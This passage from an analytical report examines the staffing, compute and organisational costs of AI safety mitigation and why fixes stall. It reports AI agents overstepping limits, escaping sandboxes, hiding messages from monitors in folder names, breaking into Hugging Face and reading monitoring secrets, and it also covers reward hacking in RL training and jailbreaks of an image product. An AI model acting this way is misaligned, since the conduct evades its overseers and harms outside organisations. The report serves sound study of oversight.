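| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, basic rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
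| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The European deadlines start when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and California's 15-day deadline starts at the discovery of the incident, so a company that monitors poorly gets more time. The code also asks for updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

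These rules leave out many of the incidents of 2026. Most of California's definition of a critical safety incident concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that copies health statistics. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like the wiki takeover, and argued for expanding them. The EU code has a category for serious cyber breaches, but it is doubtful whether it applies to an unreleased model that attacks a server in Australia. Both sets of rules require the developer to report to a public authority in Europe or California, but neither sets a deadline for warning the organisation whose system the developer's agent has entered.

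## The staff, computing power and time that mitigation takes

After building a fix, a developer needs staff and computing power to keep it working for as long as the product is on sale. Engineers have to retrain a classifier when the model changes, reviewers have to read what it flags, and the classifier runs on chips that could otherwise serve customers. Safety budgets leave out some of the time that mitigation takes, such as delays to features and the hours customers lose when a monitor wrongly stops an agent.

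*Site Reliability Engineering*, a book by Google engineers, recommends at least eight engineers for a single-site team that must always have someone on call. With week-long shifts and a lead engineer and a deputy on each, every engineer is on duty one week in four. By that standard, a developer that promises to handle urgent jailbreak reports at any hour needs about eight people, however few reports arrive.

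### Reviewing the flags

The classifier in the earlier base-rate example raised about 10,000 flags a day, of which about 95 were correct. If a reviewer can judge 200 flags a day, reading all of them takes:

10,000 ÷ 200 = 50 reviewers a day

A reviewer working an eight-hour day then has 2.4 minutes for each flag. Flags also arrive at weekends, so if reviewers work five days in seven, the developer has to employ 70 of them, plus more to cover holidays and illness. Each reviewer would see about two genuine cases a day, and someone who has just rejected 99 flags may well reject the next one without reading it closely.

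| Way to handle 10,000 flags | Reviewers needed each day | Genuine cases found, if reviewers make no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| People read every flag | 50 | 95 |
| People read a random 5% | 2.5 | About 5 |
| A second automated check removes most false flags, and people read the remaining 190 | 1 | 90 |

The second check misses five real cases, but 50 bored reviewers could easily miss more. Random sampling is a poor way to catch attackers, but it takes little work and measures how often the classifier is wrong.

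Mitigation also takes users' time. If the product blocks every flagged request and users spend five minutes rewording each one, they lose about 833 hours a day in total, twice the working time of the 50 reviewers. The developer doesn't pay for those hours, so it can easily underestimate them.

### Computing power for monitoring

Anthropic's newest classifiers probably add less than 1% to the computing power needed to run a model. Monitoring what AI agents do can take much more. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI's small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage, unauthorised access or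 attempts to defeat the safeguards.

If OpenAI couldn't get more chips, about 83 of every 100 units of computing capacity would go to the work itself and 17 to monitoring it. A job limited by inference would take twelve weeks instead of ten. OpenAI says the overhead differs substantially between workloads, so the actual delay would vary.

Anthropic's classifiers look for a few kinds of dangerous content in a conversation, while OpenAI's monitors have to follow what an agent does over a long task. The two companies' percentages therefore don't show that OpenAI is less efficient.

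### When findings arrive faster than repairs

Automated checks find problems, but engineers still have to repair them. If 40 findings arrive each week and the team closes 30, the backlog after a 13-week quarter has grown by:

(40 − 30) × 13 = 130

If the team works through findings in order, a new one now waits more than four weeks before anyone starts on it (130 ÷ 30 ≈ 4.3). The team has closed 390 findings, so it looks productive, and a manager who sees only that number won't notice the delay.

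Triage makes the backlog less dangerous. If eight of the 40 weekly findings are serious, the team can close all eight and leave only minor ones waiting. But testers sometimes misjudge severity. If they have wrongly rated 2% of the 130 waiting findings as minor, the backlog includes two or three serious findings that the team can't tell apart from the rest.

### Anthropic's security effort in spring 2026

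In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protections. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the usual access controls weren't built for, and new infrastructure kept adding to what the team had to protect.

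Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features and new ways for customers to use Claude. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer.

Much of the work was maintenance that a busy company tends to postpone. Staff cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data. They retired old configurations, made internal services verify each other's identity, and logged more of the activity on the company's machines.

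Anthropic hasn't published the exit criteria. A useful criterion would be one a colleague can test, such as "no account has permanent access to customer data, and a login with a retired key fails". Under a vaguer criterion like "improve access controls", a team could leave whenever it felt it had done enough.

The company also doesn't say how long each engineer stayed. If the average was ten weeks, the 150 engineers contributed 1,500 weeks of work, or nearly 30 years of one person's time. This estimate leaves out the researchers' time and whatever Anthropic would have earned from the postponed features.

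Even an effort of this size missed the outside evaluations in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems.

### The freeze on training environments

Anthropic's other April effort dealt with flaws in how it trained its models, and its main drawback was a month without changes. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Each set of tasks, with the software that scores them, is called an environment. If an environment rewards a model for passing a program's tests, and the model can pass by editing the tests, it may learn to cheat, which is known as reward hacking.

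Anthropic had been building tools to detect such problems since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat it had noticed only late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, however, the company was producing environments faster than staff could vet them and filter or fix the problems. The software could flag a suspect environment, but a person had to decide whether the flag was right.

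An earlier warning came in February, when Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments.

Anthropic then discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid such training because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. Staff traced the fault to several wrong settings and found other problems in code that had become messy.

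In April, Anthropic therefore froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and required environments and rewards to follow an agreed specification. The people who had built the environments used the time to test and repair them. The company also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass it before being used in another training run.

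During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after they were repaired. The figure shows that review had fallen well behind, but it doesn't measure how much harm the flawed environments had done, since a broken task may only waste computing power.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It doesn't say how often this happened or why. Overwork is a plausible cause, but vague instructions or pressure to keep an environment in use could also explain it. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This will probably slow each decision, so the company will need more reviewers unless the flags become more accurate.

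An experiment suggests what the review may prevent. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that its monitoring or reviewers had found vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave as much. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but it probably exaggerates the danger of an ordinary training run, in which most environments are sound.

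After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several more weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. By the end of August, most RL training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

For OpenAI, mitigation that summer mostly meant lost time. The company announced its first pause on 18 August, although part of the work had stopped earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down a service used for training on 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

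| What stopped | For how long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on research computers that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, with a different restart date for each workload | Staff judged each workload safe or changed it first |
| RL training on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks | OpenAI hardened and tested its research environments and extended monitoring |
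| The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Until 1 October, 11 days by OpenAI's count | OpenAI confirmed that it had closed the gap and did more red teaming |

The first disruption lasted longer than two weeks for some work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold in mid-August because they didn't yet meet the stricter security standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first to limit delays to that work. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

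OpenAI later stressed that the pause hadn't stopped all research. The company describes "great cost and delays" but gives no amount, so outsiders can't calculate what the safeguards cost or compare that with the cost of a late product.

OpenAI's September pause came after an agent accessed the internet without authorisation on the 20th. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the two conditions for restarting and reports that OpenAI wouldn't resume training the model involved. The company therefore gave up the rest of that training run as well as the time lost to the pause.

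OpenAI ended this pause on 1 October, when it restarted RL training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but it didn't announce the restart until 23 October. The 11 days are counted from the day of the incident. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so some of the work may have been paused for less time.

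Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape their sandboxes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this as high-compute red teaming, so the restart took computing power as well as time. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) explains that the researchers gave the agents code and hints. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI could have restarted sooner if it had only closed the original gap, but these other routes would have remained open.

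One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but hadn't released a new version. Users stayed exposed for months after the fix was written because nobody had reason to hurry the release.

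OpenAI itself judged that it had met its conditions. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the patches.

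### Borrowed engineers and permanent staff

Anthropic's 150 engineers came from other work and were meant to go back to it. Temporarily reassigning staff is a fast way to get people who already know the company's products and code. It suits jobs with a clear end, such as retiring an old system, much better than ongoing work such as flag review or regression testing.

In the backlog example, suppose each engineer closes two findings a week, so the original team has 15 engineers. Suppose also that the team begins a new quarter with 130 findings waiting.

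| Staff during the quarter | Closed each week | Backlog after 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 permanent | 30 | 260 |
| 20 permanent | 40 | 130 |
| 15 permanent and 10 borrowed | 50 | 0 |
| 20 permanent and 5 borrowed | 50 | 0 |

The last two teams both clear the backlog. After the borrowed engineers leave, the team of 15 falls behind again by ten findings a week, and its backlog is back at 130 a quarter later, while the team of 20 keeps up. Borrowed staff can clear old work, but a developer needs enough permanent staff to handle new work as fast as it arrives.

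The other solution is to reduce that rate. Anthropic's new specification for environments may do this by preventing some faults from being built in. If it does, a month's freeze could save review time for years. Permanent safeguards teams also need time for such improvements, because a team that spends all week on alarms can't fix what causes them. Google limits routine operational work to half of its reliability engineers' time, according to *Site Reliability Engineering*, and passes any excess back to the service's developers.

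### Goals that need the whole company

Safety teams often depend on people who don't report to them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists the company's safety goals with target dates, says that many of the goals need coordination across departments. The company publishes them partly as a "forcing function", meaning that a public deadline makes it harder for other departments to put the work off.

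Developers can still postpone deadlines they have made public. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its ambitious "moonshot" security projects from 15 May to 30 September to free staff and other resources for a broad list of security improvements, which it expected to bring more benefit. In October, it reported that it had broadly met the moonshot goals, though it had given less attention to physical security "in favor of other work". Anthropic was choosing between safety projects, so even a company that protects its safety budget from product teams may have to leave useful work undone.

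Automating red-teaming may free some staff. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the public programmes that had paid people to attack its biological weapons classifiers. On eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the human programmes. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and hasn't yet published the detailed results. Faster testing also produces findings faster, so the backlog of unfixed problems could grow unless developers add engineers or automate repairs.

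Anthropic also plans to automate investigations of some cyberattacks by January 2027, with little or no human involvement. It has dropped one routine check on samples of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Cutting a redundant check is sensible if someone occasionally confirms that it is still redundant, and Anthropic did repeat this one later.

### Budgets and headcount

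OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety resources in July 2023, when it created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

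The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power rather than a fifth of its later total. If that total doubled every year, the full amount promised would equal only 2.5% of it after three years (20% ÷ 2³). OpenAI published no schedule, so nobody could say in a given month that it was behind. The superalignment team did long-term research, so its experience is only indirect evidence about how OpenAI funds safeguards on its products. The 20% that OpenAI reported for monitoring in 2026 is a different measure. It refers to the extra computing power needed to monitor certain work.

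Developers publish very little about their safety budgets or staffing. Most of the figures they do release cover only one effort each. Anthropic did not say how many product staff it has, so its 150 engineers could be a large or small share of them, and its Roadmap gives no budget or headcount for its goals. OpenAI's monitoring percentage doesn't show what share of its total computing power goes to safety.

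Even complete headcounts would be hard to compare across companies, because one might count every engineer who works on account security and another only its alignment researchers. Workload figures would be more informative. A developer could publish how many serious findings it opened and closed each quarter, the age of the oldest one still open, and the share of flags that someone reviewed, without revealing how any attack works.

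## Why fixes stall inside organisations

A company can leave a known problem unfixed even when it has enough engineers to repair it. Testers usually can't order anyone to fix what they find, and the managers who could give that order often have a launch date to meet. Outsiders learn about disputes over fixes mainly from interviews with staff and from a few cases that employees took to politicians or the press.

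### Red teamers in China

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who work in red teaming or close to it. They found participants on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to recommend others. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 participants, six tested or managed AI risks inside technology companies, two worked for outside red-teaming firms, two worked on government projects and five were university researchers. More than half had done this work for less than a year.

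The participants often tested too late for their findings to be welcome. Eleven said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework and perhaps a missed deadline. A tester at an outside firm recalled that on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that the team should "let the blue team win" (the blue team are the defenders) to avoid trouble later.

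Another outside tester's team got into a weather forecasting system through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not repair it. The project's leaders were furious and ordered the testers to stop, which prevented further findings but did not fix the back door.

Testers are often too junior to resist such pressure. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. In another organisation, the red team consisted of four part-time interns.

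Some companies tested only for what regulators might punish. At a social media company, four people checked an AI that writes comments, each using their own list of banned words, and discussed nothing beyond the lists. An engineer at an online shopping company said that the safest company would give its customers a worse product, while regulators would go after the worst offender. Her company therefore aimed to be "the second least" compliant. Such a target falls whenever a competitor gets worse, so it isn't a safety standard.

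Ren and colleagues also found that testers who worked closely with developers could become predictable. One participant said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the bugs they expect from that training, and so run into defences the developers have already prepared. A manager told another tester not to bother with attacks documented online because the engineers would already have fixed them, an assumption that is often wrong, which is why regression tests exist.

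Working closely with developers can also help. The British and American government testers who found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers sometimes talked to its engineers every day, but they did not work for Anthropic and could choose their own attacks. The risk is probably greatest when testers both share the developers' assumptions and report to the same manager.

Accounts from 17 people, some of whom recommended one another, can show that these things happen but not how often. A third of the 15 worked at universities, and the banned-word lists reflect Chinese regulation. Ren and colleagues heard mostly from testers, so a manager might have told the weather story differently. An inexperienced tester could also mistake an ordinary scheduling decision for an attempt to suppress a finding.

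The study does cover people whom researchers rarely reach. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. If Western staff describe the same pressures, they are less likely to be peculiar to Chinese companies.

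### Earlier interviews with responsible-AI staff

Western staff describe similar pressures. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They worked more on problems such as racial bias than on weapons or hacking, but they also depended on product teams to make the changes they recommended.

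Few of the ethics workers' colleagues were hostile. Product teams typically agreed that a problem mattered but said they had no time to address it before the launch. A former ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to get in the way of someone else's launch. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because such issues rarely came up, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias.

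The case for a fix was harder to make because companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and a harm that hasn't happened yet is hard to express as a number. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users' attention had to look for proof that restricting the product would cost less than leaving it alone, but he never saw evidence that strong. OpenAI faced a similar choice before the GPT-4o update, and gave good A/B test results more weight than its testers' unease.

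When ethics staff offered engineers a way to measure fairness, the engineers asked what score they needed, 80% or 85%. There was often no clear answer. A pass mark would have made the work easier to schedule, but it might have encouraged engineers to stop as soon as they reached it.

Frequent reorganisations undid some of the progress. The same intern had three different bosses in three months and couldn't find out what his predecessors had already tried. Since ethics staff had little formal authority, they relied on personal relationships with engineers, which a reorganisation could suddenly end.

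Raising a problem could also be risky for the person who raised it. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem around a launch. He would then have had to act as a whistleblower without protection.

These interviews have their own selection bias. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have been more likely to hold a grievance, and the people with the most serious stories may have been the least free to talk.

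Other studies support parts of this account. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), an interview study by Rakova and colleagues, lists uncertainty about roles as a common reason why responsible-AI work "falls through the cracks". *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes product teams that gave ethics staff test access that didn't match the product customers used, so the people employed to find problems couldn't see the product properly. Some product teams made ethical decisions without consulting the ethics team because they believed they knew their own systems best. They were probably right, but they also had the most to lose from a delay.

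Fixes can stall for technical reasons as well as political ones. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) examines how 19 people evaluate products built on language models. People at a five-person startup and at a large company described similar trouble in turning test results into action. A startup that small has few departments to disagree over a fix, so part of the difficulty must be technical. A test may show that a chatbot gives bad advice without showing whether the engineers should change its instructions, its training or its source documents.

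Deng and colleagues found that, over the years they reviewed, companies became more aware of these problems and responsible-AI work became more routine, but staff often still lack training and support from their organisations. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and their conclusion is not favourable to the industry.

### Microsoft's Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer, a Microsoft product that makes images from written descriptions, used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. In December 2023, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager who didn't work on the product, was testing it in his own time. He reported to Microsoft that he could get past the model's safeguards, and Microsoft told him to report this to OpenAI.

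Jones then published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He took the letter down after Microsoft's legal department told him to. In January 2024, he wrote to members of Congress. Both companies said they had investigated his report and that his technique didn't bypass their safety systems.

By March, he had broadened his complaint. He told the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and Microsoft's board that he had repeatedly asked the company to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards. He had also asked for product warnings and an adult age rating for the Android app. CNBC published his account on 6 March and reproduced some of the images. Ordinary prompts could produce violent and sexualised pictures. The prompt "car accident", for example, produced images of women in underwear beside wrecked cars.

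Two days later, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several prompts from CNBC's report. Users could no longer request images of children playing assassins with assault rifles, and a new message warned them that repeated violations could lead to suspension. The "car accident" prompt still worked. Microsoft said it was continuously adjusting its controls and strengthening its safety filters.

Jones had been reporting problems for three months. After two days of publicity, Microsoft blocked prompts that CNBC had named, which suggests that it could have blocked them much earlier. But blocking a phrase leaves the model just as able to produce the image from another one, so the change doesn't show that Microsoft could have made the product safe in two days. Microsoft may already have been preparing some of the changes, though the timing makes that less likely for the prompts CNBC had named.

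The dispute was partly about what counts as a problem. The companies answered the December report by checking whether the technique bypassed their filters. But a harmful image can also come from an ordinary prompt that the filter doesn't cover. That involves no bypass, so a company that checks only for bypasses can close the report without changing the product.

Divided responsibility and a lack of staff probably contributed as well. OpenAI made the model while Microsoft ran the product, and Microsoft first referred Jones to OpenAI. Jones told CNBC that colleagues had told him the Copilot team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and had time to deal only with the worst. If so, that would explain why a report from someone outside the team got little attention.

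### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for about six weeks. The most detailed record is OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

OpenAI ran the test, called ExploitGym, in a sealed environment with some safeguards off. The agents couldn't use the internet directly, but they could fetch software from Artifactory, an internal library that many other research tasks also used.

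| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began to leave notes for one another in Artifactory, during training | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and noticed forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Made themselves administrators of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run didn't have to stop. |
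| 4–6 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | Staff took it offline, removed a shared password and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | The tests had restarted on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't yet know |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert on the 19th led staff to the truth on the 20th, and OpenAI announced it on the 21st |

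The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, such as passwords and keys, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). Some of these secrets belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert (Constantin, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 17 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, according to the company's description quoted in Fortune (2026).

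The monitoring tool raised a valid alert in June, and staff correctly found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. Staff judged that this wasn't serious enough to stop the test, but OpenAI doesn't explain why.

A simple calculation suggests that the bar for stopping should have been low. Suppose that a pause costs one day of work and a break-in costs 14 days, about the length of OpenAI's first training pause that summer. If p is the chance that the test leads to a break-in, and a pause would prevent it, pausing is worthwhile when:

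p × 14 > 1, so p > 1/14, or about 7%

This leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, and including it would lower the figure further. But the person on call sees the lost day immediately, while the 14 days are only a possibility and would fall mostly on other people.

A different failure occurred in early July. Staff now knew that the agents had taken over Artifactory, and they blocked the routes they had found. But the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board or realise how important it was, although another team had noticed it in May. The tests restarted, and within about a day the agents had reached the internet again. They rebuilt their message board by hiding messages in folder names, and used a separate, previously unknown flaw. After the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from that environment.

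The delay may also have affected the models themselves. The internal research model that did most of the damage had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and get online through Artifactory. Axios reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for such shortcuts. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke in, copied the original and got the reward.

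### The employees' e-mails

Two employees had warned OpenAI's leaders months earlier, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In e-mails the newspaper has seen, they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They said executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

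Outside researchers told The New York Times that OpenAI had dismissed them too. In July, the security company Hacktron reported a way to break into OpenAI's systems that could have let an intruder read employees' messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

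In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. The report sat in OpenAI's official reporting programme until Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the group $500. A researcher without contacts at the company might have waited much longer.

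OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took all such reports seriously, had internal channels for safety concerns and had acted immediately on the flaws outside researchers reported. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster". Wardle's account is hard to reconcile with immediate action, unless OpenAI counts from when the right engineers saw his report. The New York Times discloses in its article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the e-mails and Slack messages are stronger evidence than anonymous complaints alone.

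None of this proves that the executives' reply caused the break-in. The newspaper doesn't say which tests the employees meant or what monitoring they wanted. More monitoring might not have been enough, since staff saw the June alert and let the test continue. Hacktron and Objective-See found flaws in other parts of OpenAI, and Objective-See reported its flaw after the break-in. Neither had warned about this incident, but their experience is evidence of how OpenAI handled bad news.

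OpenAI's timeline is better evidence that an earlier response could have helped, and the company admits that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". But preventing the break-in probably required a redesign as well as a pause. When OpenAI stopped the tests in July, it restarted them with a partial fix, and the agents soon found another way out. If it had done the same on 27 June, the break-in might have happened sooner.

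Much of this timeline has no independent confirmation. METR (2026) investigated how the agents behaved, but it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't set out to check the report's claims. The Stack cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had also been warned that its training methods could lead to such an incident. If so, OpenAI had been warned about both the cause and the lack of monitoring, but a second-hand report isn't enough to establish who received the warning about training or what they did about it.

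### Causes and proposed remedies

The cases and interviews suggest at least seven reasons why fixes stall. Several often occur together.

| Cause | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the problem | One OpenAI team noticed the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about it | One named owner, with written authority to pause the work |
| Late discovery | Red teamers in China start after developers have built the software | Earlier testing |
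| Disputed severity | Microsoft and Jones disagreed about what counted as a failure | Severity levels agreed in advance, with deadlines and escalation |
| A release date | OpenAI's executives reportedly said that tests had to proceed quickly | Power to block a launch |
| The fix requires a redesign | The weather system's defenders couldn't close the back door | Earlier testing, and a stopgap with an expiry date |
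| Staff dismiss a correct report | Anthropic's reviewers rejected some correct flags as false positives | A second reviewer and outside audit |
| People who knew the problem leave | An intern had three bosses in three months | Written records, and protection for people who report problems |

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from people's own accounts of what helped them. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, only two included controlled experiments, and most relied on interviews. The case for each remedy therefore depends largely on whether it addresses what went wrong in known cases.

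**Ownership.** Suppose that a finding at the shop has to pass through four people before it reaches an engineer, and each has a 90% chance of passing it on with the details intact. The chance that it arrives is:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, or 66%

A third of findings would get lost without anyone deciding to ignore them. Assigning one person to follow each finding until someone fixes it or formally accepts the risk avoids most of these losses. The interview research on unclear roles and the information that went missing between OpenAI's teams both support this. In August, OpenAI announced plans to specify which teams must respond to a misbehaving model and who can pause the work or approve a restart. There is little evidence yet of how well this works.

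Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they had good experiences reviewing products at the design stage, because teams could still change direction easily, while late reviews led to a scramble. This is plausible and consistent with what Google found when it reviewed services just before a handover, but staff may also have remembered the early reviews more fondly because nobody was under pressure.

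Early testing can't replace tests of the finished model, and it wouldn't necessarily have revealed the unknown flaws in Artifactory. When a redesign is necessary, the company needs a temporary measure that works. OpenAI's July repair was temporary, but the company treated it as good enough to restart the tests.

A tester who can't block a launch has to persuade someone whose bonus or promotion may depend on launching. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can give up a planned release over safety findings when its leaders agree with them, but it doesn't show what happens when they disagree.

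A veto may also lead product teams to avoid showing their work to the testers who hold it. *Minimum Viable Ethics* describes teams that withheld realistic test access even from staff without a veto. Testers who can block a launch would therefore need a right to test the actual product. Their power would also need some check, since they might otherwise block every launch because nobody blames them for a delay.

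**Deadlines with escalation.** A deadline keeps a disagreement about severity from lasting until launch. For example, if the engineer on call and the product manager can't agree within an hour, the question should go automatically to someone more senior. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is stricter because it makes pausing the default. The June alert was genuine, and if the rule had existed then and covered that kind of alert, staff should have paused the test.

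OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company tested this on an incident it had already studied, so the monitoring might do worse on an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if staff then stop the test, which they didn't do in June. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if staff don't respond to an alert.

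**Protected reporting.** The anonymous OpenAI employees, the ethics worker who left his company, and Jones all had reason to fear for their jobs. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law probably wouldn't have helped Jones, who didn't do that work and whose complaint was about violent and sexual images.

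Protecting people who report problems may keep experienced staff from leaving, but it can't make anyone act on their reports. The OpenAI employees' e-mails reached top executives and Jones's letters reached Microsoft's board, but neither company was obliged to respond properly. A rule could require the company to answer in writing within two weeks, giving its reasons and naming the person who accepted the risk. No study cited here compares companies with and without such a rule.

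**Outside audit.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders can question a company's assumptions and don't share its commercial incentives. It cites tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. This is some of the best evidence for any of the remedies because it includes actual fixes. However, these developers had invited the testers, and companies that ignore their own staff may be less willing to listen to outsiders.

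Auditors often see their advice ignored too. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation didn't carry out. One rejected recommendation was enough for an auditor to answer yes, so the figure doesn't show what share of recommendations organisations ignored. Still, an audit, like an internal red-team report, can correctly identify a problem that the organisation then leaves unfixed. An auditor is more useful if the contract has them return to repeat the failed tests and lets them publish which problems the company hasn't fixed.
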